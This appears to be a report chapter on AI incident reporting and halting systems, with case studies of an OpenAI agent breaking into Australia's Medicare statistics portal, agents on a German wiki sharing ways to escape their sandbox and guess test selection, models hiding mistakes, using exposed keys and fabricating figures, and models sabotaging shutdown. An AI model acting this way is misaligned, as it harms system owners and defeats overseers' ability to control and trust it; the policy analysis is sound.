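Suppose the software at the emergency call centre discussed earlier is built on a frontier model subject to all the rules for such models. The update makes the software slow to recognise emergencies. In the first version, the monitor detects the delay during a quiet night and nobody is harmed. In the second, the software ranks a cardiac arrest below a sprained ankle, but a dispatcher notices and sends an ambulance in time. In the third, nobody notices the mistake, and the patient survives with brain damage.

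The table applies the sector rules to the same fault in two products, a driverless van that is slow to recognise pedestrians and a heart monitor that is slow to raise its alarm. It assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.

| Regime | No harm | Near miss | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 (software provider) | No | No | Yes, within 15 days |
| Article 55 and the Code (model developer) | No | No separate report | Yes, within 15 days, if the model's involvement led to the injury |
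| SB 53 and RAISE (model developer) | No | No | Probably not |
| US driverless cars (van) | No, unless the manufacturer finds a safety defect | No, unless the manufacturer finds a safety defect | Yes, within 5 days |
| US medical devices (heart monitor) | Yes, if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious injury | Yes, on the same test | Yes, within 30 days |

The state laws are aimed at catastrophes and leave ordinary accidents to other laws, so they probably do not cover even the injury. A model that ranks calls too slowly has not deceived its developer, and calling the fault a loss of control would be a stretch.

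An authority could still learn of the near miss through other duties in the AI Act. The duties to inform the authority in Article 20 (for providers) and Article 26 (for deployers) apply when there is a risk, even if nobody has been injured. If the near miss shows that the software endangers callers' health, both the provider and the call centre must tell the authority about that risk once they know of it. The provider may be more likely to recognise the risk, because it may be able to see near misses at every call centre that uses its software, while each call centre sees only its own.

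The van's near miss could also become reportable by chance, because NHTSA's definition of a crash includes cases in which the automated vehicle contributes to someone else's collision. If a cyclist swerves to avoid the van and hits a parked car, the operator may have to file a report even though the van touched nothing.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The Code of Practice defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Developers that sign it have to consider near misses in their risk assessments and include any related pattern of near misses when they report a serious incident. The AI Office may therefore learn about the near misses only after a serious incident has happened.

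The main argument for earlier reports is that an authority can combine them. Suppose ten call centres use the same software, each has 20 badly delayed rankings a year, and each delay has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a serious injury. The chance of a serious injury at any one centre in a year is less than 10%, so its managers may well conclude that the delays are tolerable. An authority that received every report would have about 50 after three months. There would still be a 78% chance that nobody had been seriously injured, but the authority would already have good reason to make the provider correct the software.

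Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only mass deaths and enormous losses, the government learns little that it would not have heard on the news. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control, even when no harm results, and unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. OpenAI had several such warnings before the Hugging Face attack. A duty to report them might have led an outsider to ask why testing continued. It might also have achieved nothing, since the company's own staff saw the events and did not grasp their importance.

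A loose legal definition of a near miss could create a very large reporting burden. An operator whose monitor raises 1,009 alarms a day, as in the earlier example, would send its regulator about 368,000 reports a year if it passed on every one. If a second check cut the alarms to 18 a day, the operator would still send more than 6,500 reports a year, and over half would be false alarms. The regulator's staff would face the same alarm fatigue as the operator's staff and would know less about the system.

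Since 11 September 2026, a company may have to meet four separate EU notification deadlines for one incident, as Chatzitheodorou explains in *Four clocks, one incident*. She sees a greater risk in the first filing, because it may become the official account and authorities may judge everything the company says later against it. A company that has to describe a near miss within hours may therefore write as little as possible.

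A reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever its tests uncover, but no law sets how thoroughly it must test, it can avoid reports by testing less. Arnold and Llerena would address this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, and would let companies submit some reports anonymously or in aggregate. Aviation offers some support for protecting those who report. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from US pilots and others, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they reported promptly.

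A duty to report every near miss would probably do more harm than good. A short list of events would be much easier to apply. It could include an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside network, disabling its monitor or copying its own weights. A developer could send a brief notice of such an event within a few days, without first proving deception or estimating the risk of catastrophe, and give the details later.

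For more ordinary products, the FDA's test of what would happen if the malfunction recurred is a better starting point than the word "could" in the Code's definition, because almost any fault could cause serious harm in some circumstances, but fewer are likely to. The FDA also lets manufacturers report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. The call centre's provider could do the same, giving the number of urgent calls its software ranked late, the total number of calls, and the software version. Without the total, the authority could not tell whether late rankings had increased because the fault was getting worse or because the centre had received more calls over the winter.

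## What happens when the authority is told late or told only part?

In 2026 OpenAI told an Australian government agency about a break-in by one of its AI agents 83 days after it happened. In 2023 the taxi company Cruise met its regulators the day after a serious collision but did not explain the worst part. A rule that prevents late reports can easily miss incomplete ones, and vice versa.

### The Medicare portal breach

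On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to compile a timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Around 4 or 5 am on Friday 19 June, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

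KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* gives the date as 18 July. This is probably a mistake for 18 June, the date given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It was still 18 June in San Francisco at the time.

OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws.

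OpenAI's email was fairly informative. It explained that a model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the email called this a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already used the flaw, so starting with that check made less sense than it would have for a stranger's tip about a possible flaw.

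| From | To | Delay | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, which had not checked the run, and Services Australia, whose systems missed the intrusion |
| Internal record | Email, 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email | Staff see it, 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35½ hours | Services Australia, which checked the inbox once a day, and OpenAI, which chose that inbox |
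| Staff see it | Portal offline, 15 September, 6 pm | About 4 days | Services Australia |
| Portal offline | Prime Minister's office and AI Safety Institute informed, 19 September | About 4 days | Services Australia and the minister's office |

OpenAI did not send its email until 83 of the 92 days between the breach and 19 September had passed. Services Australia shares responsibility for the first 54 days, because it could have detected the intruder on its own server. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

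The remaining nine days passed within the Australian government. Services Australia's security staff began sorting through the notice on a Friday afternoon and validating it on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The minister's advisers heard on Thursday, and two days later the minister's office told the Prime Minister's office.

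Services Australia had not involved the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when someone in the minister's office asked by text message whether it had. The agency's head of information security explained that staff had concentrated on verifying the flaw, fixing it and searching for signs of intrusion. That was reasonable work for a cybersecurity team, but the agency had left out the people best placed to ask why an agent with a research task had broken into a server.

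Officials contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September but did not hold a technical briefing with the company until 22 September. Gallagher said the government was not confident before the briefing that it understood what the agent had done, KBIA reports.

The known harm was small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* lists aggregate statistics and internal file names among the data the agent saw, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the government had since published the information. But the portal stayed online with its flaw for 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least the last month of them. Anyone else who found it could have used it. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting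 a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if his figure is only roughly right, 29 days is far too long to wait before telling a server's owner that strangers can run commands on it.

Services Australia also had a record of handling incidents slowly. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports a national audit's finding that the agency processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. The figure covers breaches of personal information, not warnings from software companies, but it suggests that an earlier email from OpenAI would not have guaranteed a fast response.

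### Australia's response

OpenAI attributed the gap between its discovery and its email to "validating and investigating the facts". This could justify a delay of a few days, because the company was searching an enormous number of runs and some apparent break-ins may have turned out to be ordinary web requests. But it did not need to find out everything the agent had read before warning Services Australia that the server might be open to strangers.

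Kwon gave up most of this defence at the hearing on 6 October. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times reports that the company has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. By the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

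Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected both to how late OpenAI's notice was and to how the company had sent it. OpenAI had better contacts it could have used. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by then, but nothing published shows whether Altman knew of it.

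No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of such incidents. Both said they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said it would already notify the Australian authorities within days.

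On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, but did not publish the review's findings. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia will make AI companies report immediately when their models "go rogue". But the third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

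The government intends to put mandatory safeguards into an AI bill in 2027. It also plans a safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and it is considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. It expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. National standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how to notify the government. Another recommendation would clarify when public agencies must escalate a report, which addresses the nine days that the government itself controlled.

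### What Cruise showed its regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over out of the traffic, as its designers had intended after such a collision. The woman was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

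Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise presented ended when the taxi first stopped, and the company did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

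Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The investigators found that Cruise had tried to play the full video to its regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably prevented some of them from seeing it clearly. Cruise's staff had chosen to rely on the video and did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by the time of the meetings.

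Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a hostile attitude to government, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators. Cruise paid for the inquiry, so the finding on intent calls for some caution. The disagreement about the video matters less than it seems, because a regulator who has to spot a crucial fact in a video call, without anyone pointing it out, has not been properly told.

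Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and a poor connection cannot explain that omission. At the time, NHTSA required a first report within a day and an update after ten days. In a consent order in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. It had already settled with California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, for $112,500. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

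These payments come to about $2.1 million, but losing permission to operate did Cruise much more harm. Within two months of the suspension, its chief executive had resigned and the company had cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which owned Cruise and had spent more than $10 billion on it, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. GM also cited the cost of expanding the business and growing competition, so the collision and its aftermath were only part of the reason.

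The DMV left the meeting with an account that seemed complete but omitted the one movement that showed a fault in the taxi's software. If it had been told nothing, it would have had good reason to ask questions about a collision already in the news. Had another agency not corrected it, the DMV might have gone on believing that only the other driver and the pedestrian had made serious mistakes.

### Why companies hold back

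The most defensible reason to delay a report is uncertainty. A company that reports too early may alarm people over a false positive, name the wrong victim or have to withdraw its account. But a recipient can use a report long before it is complete. Services Australia could have taken its portal offline in August and restored it a few days later if OpenAI had been mistaken. This would have inconvenienced the portal's users slightly, but it would have avoided leaving the server open for a month.

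Liability gives lawyers a reason to limit what their company writes down or sends. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government asked whether anyone had committed a crime. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters report, quotes four unnamed people who say that some OpenAI investigators wanted a wider search for agents' activity on other websites, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the sources are unnamed. Still, companies do have an incentive to limit such searches, because a narrower search produces fewer incidents to report.

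Publicity can distort a report even when nobody lies. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders focused on correcting news stories that blamed the taxi for the first impact. The other car had struck the woman first, but defending that point drew attention away from what the taxi did next.

Authorities can have the same incentive. On 18 September, after reading about OpenAI's plans to publish reports on its agents, an employee in Gallagher's office asked whether the company might go public about Medicare. Services Australia's head of information security told the office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". He may have wanted to keep attackers away from a system that his staff were still repairing, which would be a good reason for a short silence. The arrangement could also have spared a minister embarrassment. An agency that is both the victim and the authority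 should not decide alone when the public hears.

A company can most easily defend late or partial notice in public by pointing to its definitions. If it decides that an event is a research finding rather than a security incident, it can stay silent without breaking its own rules. OpenAI did this in a case involving a German wiki.

### Agents on a German wiki

DSEwiki, a website for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in a decade when OpenAI's agents began writing on it on 24 May 2026. The agents were taking timed tests that required web research, and they used the wiki to share answers. Some tried to work out how the test questions were chosen. Others shared ways to escape their restricted computing environment, including disguising a forbidden web request as traffic to a permitted address.

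A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, and the agents set up backup pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would. The editing stopped the next day.

The public heard nothing until 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, published a report based on the wiki's edit history. They found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki under more than 3,700 names and about 1,000 more on other sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role the following day, 76 days after the visits from its network. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks, though the visits don't prove that anyone senior understood what was happening.

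OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as a research question, and had published its findings in research papers and in the documents that accompany new models. It regarded the Hugging Face attack differently because it had compromised the security of two companies. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described.

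This distinction has some merit. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and anyone could edit the site. OpenAI eventually reported the episode to the European Commission, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode fits poorly into the EU code the company has signed.

The posts included instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls, which are security information whatever the company calls the event. They also affected an outsider, the moderator, who spent time deleting messages without knowing who was responsible for them. OpenAI could have told him without first deciding whether the agents' behaviour was a security incident or a research finding.

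A company can also mislead an authority by answering a broad question as if it covered only a narrow category. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. If it had answered no on the grounds that the wiki case was not a security incident, it would have misled them much as Cruise misled the DMV.

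### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on individual cases. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*.

The new framework fixes part of the problem of definitions. Any employee can flag behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, whether or not it harms anyone. The safety and alignment teams investigate what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

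| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require telling third parties | None |

The wiki episode would clearly meet this definition. OpenAI also says it will publish cases before it has fully explained them or finished its safeguards, which would remove one of the usual excuses for waiting.

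The six initial reports show how broad the definition is. In one case, a model wrote instructions into its task summaries that told later versions of itself to hide mistakes or invent missing information. In another, a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for accidentally exposed access keys and used them without permission. When that did not produce the information it needed, it made up the figures. The first case mainly interests researchers, but the owners of the keys in the second had good reason to want a warning before the public received a report.

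OpenAI has set no time limit for its third track, which covers the cases where an outsider is most likely to need one. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track. The Medicare breach probably would have too, since it involved a foreign government's server. In that case, OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September would not have missed any deadline. If OpenAI had put the breach on the second track when it recorded it on 12 August, the target date would have been 28 August, nearly two weeks before the email.

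A publication deadline would have been wrong for the Medicare case anyway. If OpenAI had published details in August, while the flaw was still open, attackers could have read them at the same time as Services Australia. The owner of an affected system needs a private warning immediately, but public disclosure can wait until the owner has fixed the flaw.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's senior safety leaders decide which cases go further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI acknowledges it needs more objective criteria and says it will develop them with other companies, outside researchers and regulators. OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until those criteria and reporting channels exist, an outsider can't tell whether a month without reports was free of incidents. OpenAI warns that the published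 cases do not show how often misalignment occurs.

### Which remedies would help?

A named contact, staffed at all hours, could have saved several days. The email to Services Australia sat unread for 35½ hours even though the agency has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock. If OpenAI had telephoned that centre, staff could have started on Thursday and perhaps avoided the quiet weekend. The call would not have shortened the 83 days before the email.

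OpenAI also needed to provide a contact. Australian officials reached its local team on 16 September but waited until the 22nd to talk to its security engineers in San Francisco. A notice should therefore give the number of someone who understands the incident and will answer that day. A government could likewise publish one number for reports to any of its agencies, because an AI developer whose agents may end up on any website cannot be expected to know which inbox each agency reads.

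**A short first notice.** This would have made the largest difference to the Medicare case, because it could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. By 12 August the company could probably have written something like this:

> On 19 June one of our AI models ran commands on your Medicare statistics server without a password. The flaw may still be open. We do not yet know everything the model read. Please call our duty engineer on this number. We will update you tomorrow.

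Cruise had to report its crash to NHTSA within a day, but its report left out that the vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. A blank box marked "Describe what happened" makes such an omission easy. A form could instead ask whether the vehicle moved after the impact, so that leaving out the dragging would require a false answer. For an AI agent, the form could ask which outside systems it reached, whether that access is still open, and what the company has not yet checked.

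A company should also be able to correct its first notice without penalty, as long as it does so promptly and did not know the truth when it wrote. Otherwise its lawyers will spend the first day removing every sentence that might turn out to be wrong.

The case for confidential reporting in aviation goes back to December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA's. NASA runs the confidential system that followed, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons.

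It is hard to measure how many accidents this has prevented. The system also depends on there being many airlines and pilots, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. If someone reported that 1,200 agents had built a message board, other developers would quickly guess whose they were. Confidentiality would work better for staff than for their employers, and better for near misses than for break-ins. NASA's system does not shield pilots who report accidents or crimes, and an AI version should not let a developer hide a break-in from its victim.

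**Protection for staff who report**

In both cases, many people inside the company knew more than the authority did. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, and unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known of the wiki for weeks. They also alleged that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denies that its lawyers did so. OpenAI's framework lets employees raise concerns, but those concerns go to OpenAI itself.

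The clearest evidence that whistleblower protection can work comes from car safety. A former Hyundai engineer gave NHTSA information about delayed engine recalls at Hyundai and Kia, which led to penalties against both companies. In 2021 NHTSA awarded him more than $24 million under a US law that gives whistleblowers a share of large penalties. He had lost his job before he received the award, and one success does not show how many people stay silent.

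California's SB 53 protects some staff at AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It probably would not protect an employee who told a German wiki moderator about 17,000 posts on his site, because the posts did not threaten a catastrophe. A better law would protect anyone who in good faith tells a regulator or a victim about unauthorised access by an AI system, however small the damage.

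A penalty for concealing a breach works only if the company expects someone to find out. Suppose a breach will cost a company $1 million in claims and lost business if it becomes known, and there is a 10% chance of that happening without a report. Silence then has an expected cost of $100,000, while reporting costs $1 million. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $9 million, because the company would then face a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million in total.

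If protection for staff raises the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the necessary penalty falls from $9 million to just over $1 million. If the chance of discovery stays at 10% but a discount for prompt reporting halves the cost of the breach to $500,000, the necessary penalty falls to $4 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Australia's plan to combine large penalties with some protection for timely reporters is more promising than either measure alone.

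A developer that needs no permit cannot lose one as Cruise did, so a government would have to rely mainly on fines. It can set these in proportion to turnover, as the EU does, but should reserve the heaviest for companies that knew and kept quiet. If it punished every late discovery as severely, companies would have little reason to search billions of old runs for break-ins that nobody else has noticed.

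## Should the system be halted, restricted or left running?

Once someone with authority knows about a departure, a milder response is often better than a halt. Milder responses usually disrupt less and may remove most of the danger, while a badly planned halt can create a new danger.

### Seven responses, from mildest to strongest

The courier company could respond to its robot's fast cornering in any of these ways:

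| Response | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the 6 km/h corners for an engineer to read later | The robot keeps cornering fast |
| Alert | Sends the dispatcher a message | Nothing changes until she acts |
| Require human approval | Makes the robot wait for her permission at each busy crossing | Robots wait in the street when she is busy |
| Remove permissions | Caps the robot's speed or bars it from some streets | The danger may lie in something the robot can still do |
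| Switch to a simpler controller | Hands the steering to a basic program that follows a fixed route at 2 km/h | The basic program may not cope with a blocked pavement |
| Return to an earlier version | Reinstalls last month's software | The old software may not work with parts that have changed since |
| Halt | Parks the robot at the kerb | Deliveries end, and stopping in the wrong place is dangerous |

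The order is approximate. For example, reinstalling old software can return the robot to full service, but it changes far more than a speed cap does.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare, slow and expensive. If an AI agent pays 300 invoices an hour and a person needs one minute to check each, the company needs five people doing nothing else. If only six of those invoices exceed $10,000 and the company checks just those, one person needs six minutes an hour. Even then, that person may become careless over time.

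Removing permissions suits an agent that is drifting gradually from its task. Perez calls this a "soft stop"; a "hard stop" revokes the agent's identity and all its authorisations. He cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. With that warning, an operator could remove the agent's access to email before it sends the wrong message and let it finish the rest of its work.

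Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the safety-engineering case for a simpler controller in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, which they consider infeasible for AI. They would therefore guard the AI with simpler, conventionally engineered systems. For example, a program that blocks any trade above a fixed limit needs no AI and is easy to test.

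A guard for a driverless car is much harder to build because it has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes AI, so it may not be independent of the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that every safeguard brings new hazards. A fire suppression system, for example, can itself fail. Attackers can also target the safeguard. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The malware could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely.

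There is little data on which responses developers choose. For *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues asked how autonomous components handled errors and violations, and 34 developers answered. The most common response was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%), having the system take some action by itself (16%), adapting the mission (14%) and treating the violation like any other system failure (14%). Only 3% took control away from the operator.

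Respondents could choose several answers, but the percentages add up to roughly 100, so they are probably shares of answers rather than of developers. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests, as the researchers collected the answers between April and June 2019. Only 12% of the components used machine learning then, and many respondents worked in the space industry. The survey is reasonable evidence that developers preferred to tell a person first, but not that companies with AI agents do so today.

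### Knight Capital: 97 emails and a repair that made things worse

On 1 August 2012, ordinary software caused Knight Capital, a US trading firm, to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An AI trading agent could fail in much the same way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The eighth server still had an old function, Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began to trade without keeping count of what it had already bought or sold. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small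 customer orders.

An internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, each mentioning Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Staff then tried to return to an earlier version by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg as well. Going back would have helped only if the new code had been at fault, which nobody had yet established.

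Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect the system, so they looked for the cause while it kept trading. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. That average is only a rough guide, because the total also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold its unwanted shares. But a halt after ten minutes would probably have saved most of the money, even if finding the fault had taken all day.

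An automatic limit could have blocked the orders sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that would block further orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Stopping the program left these positions open, and people had to close them.

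### What counts as a safe stop?

IEC 60204-1, an international safety standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Suppose the courier's robot is on a steep hill. A category 0 stop immediately cuts the software's control of the wheels, but if the robot brakes with its motors, it may roll into the road. A category 1 stop slows the robot before cutting that control, but the robot still needs a parking brake that holds without electricity. After a category 2 stop, the motors can hold the robot in place, but faulty software might set it moving again. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

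An escalator comes closest to having a safe state that anyone can bring about, because stationary steps rarely hurt people, but a sudden stop can throw riders off balance. For ordinary stops, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

A chemical plant may be most dangerous just after somebody cuts the power. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Under US law, a court that halts a dangerous workplace must still let people stay if they are needed for a safe and orderly shutdown.

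A monitor that alerts a person without stopping the AI system should confirm to whoever raised the alarm that help is coming. Modern British trains have a similar arrangement. A passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who decides whether to continue to the next platform. This is sensible, because stopping one train affects the trains behind it and may strand passengers in a tunnel, but passengers need to know that somebody has received the message. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little response, and about 13 of them climbed down onto the track.

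The safe state for a car in traffic depends on the situation. Stopping in its lane may cause a rear-end collision, and pulling over is dangerous if someone is under the car, as happened with the Cruise taxi.

### Lac-Mégantic: a train that had already stopped

A machine that has reached a safe state needs something to keep it there. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles (11 km) above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure.

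Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and just before 1 am the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town about 15 minutes later, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters had a good reason to shut down the burning engine, but it was also helping to hold the train in place. Anyone who halts an AI system likewise needs to check what else depends on it. An agent that manages a building's heating, for example, may also be keeping its pipes from freezing. After the accident, regulators in Canada and the United States concentrated on how to secure trains once they stop. Canada's transport ministry banned railways from leaving locomotives coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous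 goods unattended on main track.

### Halting an agent with tasks half done

A software agent has no wheels to brake, but it may leave work unfinished in several places. Perez identifies six sites where somebody could halt one:

| Where to act | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions it has already issued | The model's developer |
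| Connections to tools | No access to a particular tool | The agent may try again or use another tool | The deployer |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program ends | Another copy may start elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
| The servers running the model | No answers to requests | The program and any tool calls already made | The model's developer |
| The processors | No computing on them | Effects already produced in other systems | The chip maker or a regulator |
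| The power supply | All local computing ends | Effects already produced in other systems | A utility or data centre |

Perez adds a seventh site from the Hugging Face incident, the shared software store through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. Closing the store could have cut the agents off from one another while leaving them running.

Halting a system doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made. Suppose an AI agent has paid 120 of 200 suppliers when somebody cuts its power. The power cut may destroy the agent's records, and if an employee then restarts the list from the top, those 120 suppliers get paid twice. To stop the agent safely, staff must be able to tell which invoices remain unpaid. It is therefore better to revoke the agent's access to the bank, then cancel any scheduled payments, save its logs, and only then shut down the program.

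This sequence doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, which matters because some models resist instructions to shut down. Schlatter and colleagues, whom Perez cites, ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. The scenarios were artificial, and the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16% on a benchmark with more realistic tasks. That rate is still too high for an operator who can halt an agent only by asking it to stop.

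### When is a halt worth its cost?

A simple rule compares the harm that a halt can be expected to prevent with what the halt costs. Halt if

p × e × H > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, e is the share of the harm that a halt would prevent, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of halting.

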